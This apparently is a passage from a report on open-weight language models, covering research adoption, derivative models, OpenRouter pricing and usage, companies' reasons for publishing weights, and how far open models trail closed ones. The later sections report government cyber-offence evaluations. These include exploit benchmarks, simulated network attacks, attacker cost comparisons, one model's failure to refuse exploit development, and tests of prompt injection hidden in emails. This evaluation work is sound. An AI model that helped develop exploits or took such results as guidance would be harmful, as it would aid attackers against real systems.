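The CSET study shows what researchers can do with weights, but its sample was too selective to show how common open models are in science. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, looked for language models in the full text of 21.3 million articles, using software to narrow them down:

1. **Find the names.** A search for 98 families of models found possible matches in 339,787 papers.
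2. **Remove false matches.** "Solar", for example, is a language model but usually refers to energy. This left 220,844 papers.
3. **Separate use from mention.** A paper counted only if its authors had trained, tested or otherwise used a model, which left 178,531.
4. **Remove writing aids.** Many authors disclose that ChatGPT helped them edit a manuscript. Without these statements, 167,451 papers remained.
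5. **Select the dates.** Of these, 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026.

For the second and third steps, researchers labelled 150 passages by hand and checked that a DeepSeek model agreed with them. DeepSeek then labelled 1,500 passages for each task, and the researchers used these to train a smaller model that processed the rest. In tests, the smaller model agreed with DeepSeek 89% of the time on whether a passage showed that the paper used a model. One such passage was enough to count a paper as using a model, so papers that mention a model many times in passing were more likely to be counted by mistake.

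About 60% of the papers used several model families, often to compare them. Dunivin focused on the other 40%, which used only one, because they better show which model researchers prefer when they need only one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight model. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

Dunivin tracked the growth of open-weight models in 48,129 single-family papers that had enough author information. The open-weight share of these papers rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure is lower than 44.0% because papers that used open-weight models were more often missing author information.

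Much of this growth came from Chinese model families, which accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in the single-family papers of 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 49.9%. Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and Mistral's was 0.8%.

The choice also depended on where the researchers worked. Dunivin estimated these probabilities for single-family papers in 2026, adjusting for differences between research fields:

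| Authors | Chose a Chinese open-weight model | Chose another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lead author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

"Lead author" here means the first or last author named on the paper. Researchers with no link to China were still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one, so Qwen's overall lead depends heavily on researchers in China. The size of the national difference is uncertain because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026.

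### Does openness benefit research in general?

Dunivin concludes that scientists have not generally turned toward open science. If researchers at Chinese institutions valued openness for its own sake, they should also have chosen models such as Llama more often than other researchers did, and they didn't. Price, performance and ability in Chinese may better explain why they chose Qwen, although the study could not separate these motives.

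This is good evidence about why researchers choose models, but they can benefit from openness even if they chose a model for another reason. A laboratory that picks Qwen because it handles Chinese well can still keep a copy, repeat an experiment years later or retrain the model. The concentration weakens the broader claim that publishing any model's weights will help science. Researchers made little use of some open models, and if Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, they would lose future versions of the family behind half of this work.

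Dunivin also counts a paper as using open weights if its authors only prompted Qwen, even through a hosted service. They may have benefited from a cheaper model without needing the weights. The 44.0% therefore does not measure the share of research that only open weights make possible.

### What researchers would have done otherwise

Neither study shows how much research would have disappeared if developers had kept the weights private. Suppose 100 teams each publish a paper using a fine-tuned Qwen model, and 90 of them would otherwise have fine-tuned Llama. Qwen's release then made at most ten of those papers possible, though it may have improved the rest. Llama's decline as Qwen rose suggests that some teams did use Qwen in place of Llama.

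Without open weights, other teams could have used a closed model's API, trained a small model themselves or studied a different question. "The Reversal Curse" found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". The researchers fine-tuned both GPT-3, through the API, and the first LLaMA, and found the same failure in each, so they could probably have made the main discovery with either one.

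Paper counts can also understate what a release contributes. In 2021 Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model while leaving most of its weights unchanged, and more than 4,000 later papers have cited it. Academics helped to write 87% of the papers in the CSET sample, but companies that use open models often publish nothing, so that figure may reflect who publishes as much as who benefits.

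Researchers relied on released weights well before ChatGPT. *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* (2022) reports that, of 20 papers checked from EMNLP 2021, a leading conference on language processing, 14 had fine-tuned an existing model and none had pretrained one from scratch. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that much research would have been difficult without published weights.

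Most of the open models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and the best models available at the time were closed. Publishing weaker models while withholding the strongest would have preserved most of the uses in the sample. Researchers would still have lacked a better starting point for fine-tuning and the chance to study the internals of a model with frontier abilities.

### Derivative models as a second record

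Hugging Face also records follow-on work, because people who adapt a model often upload the result there and name the original. The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in the same week, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The Chinese news account cited earlier gave more than 170,000.

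Many derivatives contain no new research. A common example is a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format often used to run models at home. If the total of 151,448 includes them all, they make up about 19% of it. These copies are reasonable evidence of access because they help people use the model, but they are poor evidence that anyone has invented something new.

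*ZipLLM* (2025) found that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were identical to another file, often because someone had re-uploaded an unmodified model.

The counts are also incomplete. Uploaders decide whether to name the original model, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Many researchers never upload their fine-tuned models.

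*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count. It includes a derivative only if it comes from one of about 1,500 major language models and has more than five downloads, and it excludes copies converted for home use. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Enough spam still got through to distort the June 2024 figures, so Qwen's lead is more certain than the number of useful models people have built on it.

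Raising the download threshold would remove more spam, but also some good models. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* tested over 2,000 models and found little-known fine-tuned versions that outperformed the most popular fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Testing what each derivative can do that its parent cannot would give a better count, but it takes far more work than reading a tag.

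Some derivatives become the basis for further work. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models that developers made by altering an original at least twice. But adaptation doesn't always serve the users whom large developers neglect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that derivatives tended to shift from supporting several languages to supporting only English.

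## Prices, usage and revenue in the market for models

Papers and derivative models show only the open-weight work that people publish. Companies that build a model into their own products usually publish nothing, but some buy access through marketplaces that record every request. The dominant marketplace is OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to hundreds of open and closed models through one account and lets them switch models with a small change to their code. OpenRouter passes each request to the model's developer or, for open models, to one of the companies that host them.

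### Low prices and few buyers

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's sales from May to September 2025. That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Yet they processed only about 20% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, brought in $76,000.

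Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition among hosts, though closed developers don't publish what their models cost to run. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. Five outlets offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

An open model that scores 90% as high as a closed one can still make many more errors. If the closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the open one answers 72, the open one makes 40% more errors, which matters to a company whose software acts on the answers.

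Many buyers paid more for a closed model that scored lower, so ability cannot explain the whole difference in sales. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% to 67%) and on a programming test (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing open models wherever these were both better and cheaper. They calculated this in four steps:

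1. **Find a better alternative.** For each closed model and each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less.
2. **Switch the users.** Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and multiplied them by the difference in price.
3. **Vary the choices.** They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57.4% to 80.0% of OpenRouter's revenue, with a middle value of about 70.6%.
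4. **Scale up.** They applied the 70.6% to an estimated $35.1 billion that buyers worldwide would spend on API access in 2025.

The last step is the least reliable. The $35.1 billion is a projection from a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, so spending in the second half would have to be about three times as high. Two other methods put the market at $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, which would raise the savings to as much as $48.3 billion. The $60.4 billion figure is hard to believe because it starts from an estimate that OpenAI's API was earning $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, which would give OpenAI only about 4% of the market.

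The estimate of a 70% saving on OpenRouter itself is better supported, but it assumes that models differ only in price and test scores. It leaves out a company's cost of testing a new model and rewriting instructions tuned to the old one. It also assumes that the open model would need the same number of tokens. At the average prices above, if the open model used twice as many, the saving would fall from 88% to 75%.

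Some of the saving also has little to do with openness, since buyers could have moved from an older closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one. Nagle and Yue therefore also calculated how much more users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The extra cost was only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market.

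These figures leave out chat subscriptions, fine-tuned models, and models that people run on their own machines. They also leave out what open weights contribute to research and later models, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than the savings.

Some buyers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability that benchmarks miss or a supplier they could hold legally responsible. Nagle and Yue also spoke to organisations that wrongly believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors. They could not separate these motives, so it is unclear how much of the $24.8 billion buyers wasted.

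### How buyers weigh price against ability

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated how much price matters to OpenRouter's customers. They compared 261 paid versions of models between February 2024 and May 2026, adjusting for each model's developer, its speed and other features. They combined many benchmarks into one measure of capability, in standard deviations. Their main result, in simplified form, is:

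log of a version's relative share of tokens = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × log of its price + other factors

By this estimate, halving a version's price raises its share by about 60%, and raising its capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share by about fifteen.

This could explain much of the preference for closed models. In early 2024 the best open model was 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier. By the formula, that gap would give it an eighth of the leading closed model's share if the two cost the same. Charging one-sixth of the leader's price would multiply its share by 3.4, which is not enough to catch up. By spring 2026 the gap had narrowed to 0.39 standard deviations, which would give the open model about a third of the leader's share at equal prices. The same discount would put it slightly ahead.

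Buyers may care more about price than the main estimate suggests. That estimate compares different models, and expensive ones may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make high prices seem less of a deterrent than they are. When Zhang and colleagues instead followed closed versions whose price changed, the coefficient was 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. The prices developers choose imply values of about 1.4 to 2. At a value of 2, halving the price would quadruple a version's share. The direct estimates suggest a fairly weak response, but no one has run an experiment that would resolve the question.

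Buyers also need time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new release, and competitors release a comparable model more than once every two weeks. At any given time, many customers will therefore be using a model that was recently overtaken. Nagle and Yue assume in their calculation that all of them switch in the first week that a better open model is available, so they probably count some savings that buyers made a few weeks later.

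The two studies also differ on whether buyers avoid models because they are open. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and scores. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for which company developed the model, and found no clear penalty for openness. The gap in use may therefore reflect buyers' preference for companies such as Anthropic and Google, although Zhang and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out a penalty.

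### How prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 model prices from 2020 to 2026. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, while Google charged $0.10 for the much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models costing less than $0.50 and about every 1.5 years among those costing $0.50 to $5. Above $5 there was no clear trend.

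The most expensive group shows no trend partly because of how Du grouped the models. When a developer cuts its best model's price from $30 to $3, the model moves out of that group, so the group's average does not reflect the full cut. The trends in the cheaper groups also fit the scattered data poorly.

Du found that prices began to fall faster around May 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek introduced its open V2 model at $0.14. Because a closed model and an open one launched in the same month, the timing cannot show how much of the faster decline came from open competition.

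Zhang and colleagues found that prices on OpenRouter, adjusted for capability and other features, fell by about 71% a year. This happened mainly because developers launched new models that offered more capability for the same money. They rarely discounted models already on sale, and only 3.5% of paid versions changed price in a typical week. Competition therefore hurts the owner of an older closed model mainly by drawing away its customers.

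### Usage up to late 2026

Open models' share of usage rose soon after Nagle and Yue's data ended. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, examined records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for a16z, an investment firm that has funded it, so both companies have an interest in presenting the marketplace as important.

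Much of the growth came from Chinese open models, which rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's two main models supplied over half of all open-model tokens at the start of this period, but by the end no single model supplied more than a quarter.

Taboga extends the record to July 2026. The table compares OpenRouter's weekly tokens for closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with those for all other models.

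| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four US companies | Everything else | Four companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models grew nearly forty-fold in eighteen months, but their share of traffic fell by almost two-thirds. Nearly all of the fall came in the last six months, when their traffic almost tripled while traffic to all other models grew more than fifteen-fold. The remaining 77% includes both open models and closed models from other companies, such as those that Chinese developers sell only through an API.

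OpenRouter's total usage reached 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Useful work has probably grown more slowly, because coding agents on the site went from using 41,000 tokens per request in March to 118,000 in October, as they read more files and took more steps for each task. A model that needs more tokens for the same job also gains a larger share of tokens without doing more for its users.

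Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of revenue. If the July traffic had sold at the average prices of summer 2025, with everything outside the four companies' closed models sold at the open price, the four companies would have earned about 71% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens. Anthropic earned the most revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026 that Zhang and colleagues examined.

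Some customers have switched completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. For companies with large bills, such savings can easily exceed the cost of switching.

### Customers that marketplaces miss

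Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less in 2025. Its customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to change models, and about half of the traffic it classifies is programming. If one large coding agent changes its default model, models' shares of OpenRouter traffic can move sharply without many separate buyers choosing a different model.

OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or another company's own chat product, as well as those who download weights and run them privately. Large companies with negotiated contracts are also mostly missing, because they usually buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. The data make open models look more popular than they are by excluding ChatGPT, but less popular by excluding private use.

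Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter, on balance, overstates the popularity of open models because its customers like to experiment. This seems likely if popularity is measured by spending, since the biggest closed developers earn most of their money outside it. It is less certain if popularity is measured by usage, because nobody counts the tokens that people generate by running open models on their own computers.

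Traffic has also grown rapidly outside OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products. But OpenRouter's paid revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue, so its customers' spending is a poor guide to the market's growth.

### The incentive to push the frontier

Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly a model loses value, which bears on Dean Ball's objection that open weights discourage investment in frontier models.

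Customers leave a model when a better one appears, even though its weights do not wear out. On OpenRouter, the typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its launch period and 96% in a year. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. Revenue in dollars often held up much better, because the market grew about twelvefold over the same year.

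Zhang and colleagues calculate a version's yearly loss of share, on a logarithmic scale, as:

capability coefficient × (1 − the version's share) × yearly growth in frontier capability

With a coefficient of 2.74, a share of 1.6% and growth of 1.03 standard deviations a year, the result is 2.78, which means a loss of about 94% of that share in a year. Some of this pressure would remain even if every closed developer stopped improving its models, because open models would continue to advance. If open models had 19% of the market, each closed developer would still lose about 41% of its share in a year.

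The study then considers what would happen if open models improved relative to the frontier by 0.36 standard deviations, about as much as they did between early 2024 and spring 2026. In the model, this has three effects:

- **Companies that build applications gain.** A better cheap alternative is worth between 18% and 49% of a year's spending on paid models to them.
- **Closed models lose value faster.** The open share rises from 19% to 39%, and a closed developer's yearly loss to open models rises from about 41% to 66%.
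- **The private reward for progress falls further behind its value to society.** Closed developers capture less of the benefit that their improvements bring.

To see why the reward falls short, suppose a developer improves its model. It gains partly by taking profits from competitors, which makes the developer richer without benefiting society as a whole. Its customers also gain more than they pay for, and the developer cannot collect this extra benefit. If the profits it takes are smaller than the benefit it cannot collect, it will invest less in progress than society would want. Under standard assumptions about pricing, the ratio between the two is:

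(1 − open share − developer's share) / (1 − developer's share)

With an open share of 19% and a developer's share of 27%, the ratio is 0.74, meaning that the developer takes 74 cents from competitors for every dollar of benefit its customers keep. When open models improve, this falls to 51 cents, so the shortfall grows.

This gives Ball's argument some support, but the part about open models is mostly theoretical. The theory treats everything outside the main paid models as an open alternative. In the data, this group consists of free services, small models and others that the researchers could not match to benchmark scores. Popular paid open models such as DeepSeek's count as ordinary competitors instead. The group's share also fell from 27% to 15% after May 2025, although open models had moved closer to the frontier. The 39% is therefore not a forecast of open models' future market share.

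The calculation also includes only profits and customers' gains. In Gan's model of a race between labs, which includes the danger of catastrophe, competing developers move much too fast. More investment in frontier models would be good for society only if the extra benefits outweighed any extra danger.

Frontier spending has continued to rise as open models have improved, though it might have risen faster without open competition. One reason for the rise may be that a developer carries its data, methods and experience into its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its customers.

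Competition can also lead companies to release models sooner. Within days of Kimi K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 to top the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models until a rival launches one, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

### Why companies publish weights

Publishing a model lets other companies sell it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the cheapest outside host typically charged about 27% of the developer's price for the same weights. A developer therefore needs some other source of income or a reason to accept the loss.

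Habibi examines this choice in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, using 86 models with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. For every 10 points a new model scored above the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. The model's absolute score made almost no difference once Habibi accounted for this lead. For-profit companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies.

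Habibi explains this with a model of a company that owns some of the applications that could use its language model. If it publishes the weights, outside programmers improve the model and the company's applications benefit. If it keeps the weights private, it can sell access, but outside programmers work on the best open competitor instead. A large lead lets the company charge more, so it publishes the weights only when its lead is below a certain threshold.

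The theory also predicts that companies owning a moderate share of the applications are the most likely to publish. A company with few applications gains little from outside improvements and would rather sell access, while one that owns nearly all of them can make most of the improvements itself. Even the largest technology companies are probably in between, because language models have many uses. Microsoft's patent filings, for example, cover only 12% of the technical categories that appear in filings on language generation.

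The regression supports the prediction about a company's lead better than the one about its size. The result for large companies comes from three developers, and none of them has a large enough market share to test whether a near-monopolist would stay closed. The 86 models are also an incomplete sample, since developers and testers are more likely to report scores for good models.

Safety concerns alone could also explain why developers with a large lead withhold their models, because a model far ahead of every open one is the most likely to give attackers something new. Habibi's theory gives a reason to be wary of this explanation, because a company with a large lead can profit from rules that slow down open competitors.

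Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate whether publishing a model pays for itself. In their economic model, a developer decides how much of its work to make public, and other companies then choose which model to build on. Using data from Hugging Face and developers' documentation, they find that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They conclude that developers expect most of the return later, when they can use what others learned from adapting the current model to improve their next one and attract more users.

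This estimate is preliminary and does not directly measure the later benefits. Jamison and Yu choose the costs so that their model matches what developers did, then assume that future gains explain whatever the immediate benefits don't. The estimate could therefore count other motives, such as pleasing a government or raising a company's profile before a share sale, as expected improvements to the next model. Developers also get little feedback from people who run published weights privately.

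### Recent choices by Meta, OpenAI and Chinese developers

Meta closely resembles the kind of company Habibi describes. It can use language models throughout its social networks and advertising business, and in 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he did not expect Llama to bring in much revenue in the near term. Meta's plan to open the Muse Spark line after a closed launch also fits Habibi's model, in which a company can sell access while its lead is valuable and release the weights once the lead has shrunk.

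OpenAI depends more on selling access, so the theory would predict that it stays closed. But it published gpt-oss, which let it compete for users who wanted their own copy of a model while keeping its best product closed. Taboga compares such releases to Microsoft's support for Linux, a free operating system that Microsoft had once opposed. Microsoft earned money by running Linux for customers on its cloud service. A closed AI company can similarly give away one model and charge for coding tools, search, technical support and security guarantees.

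Alibaba has another reason to publish weights, because it runs a cloud business and many applications. It kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model private, but only briefly.

Moonshot and Z.ai fit Habibi's theory less well. They own few applications, so the theory predicts that they would keep their models private and sell access. But selling access takes computing power and customers' trust, and Chinese start-ups are short of both. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

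Moonshot still keeps some of the revenue. It charges for its own hosted service, and Kimi K3's licence requires large resellers to negotiate with it. Moonshot had reached annual recurring revenue of $300 million by June 2026, before Kimi K3's release, and was reportedly seeking a share listing that would value it at about $30 billion. If it gains more computing power and wins customers' trust, it will have more to lose by releasing the weights of its next model.

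## How far open weights trail closed models

Moonshot did publish its next large model, releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored about as high as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

This delay, called the capability lag, matters to both safety and innovation. If open models match a closed one after five months, withholding the closed model's weights can keep its abilities scarce for about five months at most. People who depend on open weights also have to work that far behind the frontier. Estimates of the lag range from two to ten months, mainly because researchers use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

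### How to measure the lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. On an index that puts models from different years on one scale, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag is shortest when measured at an open model's release, because it then grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, 93 days after closed models had passed its level.

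Test scores are also uncertain, so researchers have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated its combined index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

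For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an estimated score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end was higher than the estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

A lag in months does not show how much less an open model can do. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

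2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

If closed models improved faster and doubled the length every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored higher on Epoch's general index than Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the Kimi model weaker than Opus 4 on multi-step cyber and software tasks.

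### The UK tests of cyber ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models' ability to attack computer systems, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Models attempted 70 problems in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Of these, 18 needed only a technical background and 8 needed at least ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Models had five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
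- **Simulated networks.** In The Last Ones, a model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
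| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. On the short tasks, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) places DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which suggests a lag of 5 to 8 months.

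The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although this would help only with steps that DeepSeek sometimes completes. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

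AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that the open models matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The comparison could not show how long open models would take to repeat those advances.

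### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks with a method developed for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

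In April, CAISI (2026) used this method to place DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber gap agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. The general gap is larger than the one in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), where GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis index.

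The percentages below show why the choice of benchmarks matters so much.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
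| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models scored close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it can't show much difference between them. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

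GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it did not refuse to develop an exploit in any of ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models. The results therefore show what those models can do without filters, and an ordinary customer may get much less help from them. An attacker who cannot get past the filters on a stronger closed model might find GLM-5.2 more useful, so withholding weights can keep attackers behind for less time than the lag in ability.

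### Kimi K3 and working exploits

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the strongest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
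| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

ExploitBench tests how well models can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Models also earn credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the browser, so Kimi K3 could score 32.2% without ever achieving code execution. The closed models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

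These results show how far Kimi K3 scored below the frontier in July, but not how many months behind it was. Raschka's general index put it 95 days behind, level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment. Kimi K3 therefore appears to trail GPT-5.5 at exploits despite matching it in general ability, but by much less than it trails the strongest models. The two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint evaluation than in CAISI's own.

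The one complete attack also matters, because if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, a possibility that The Last Ones does not simulate.

### Measurements since the summer

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When the security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading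 models.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. This lag looks longer than the four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but Epoch published its figure in mid-October. If Epoch counted back from then, the lag was closer to five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

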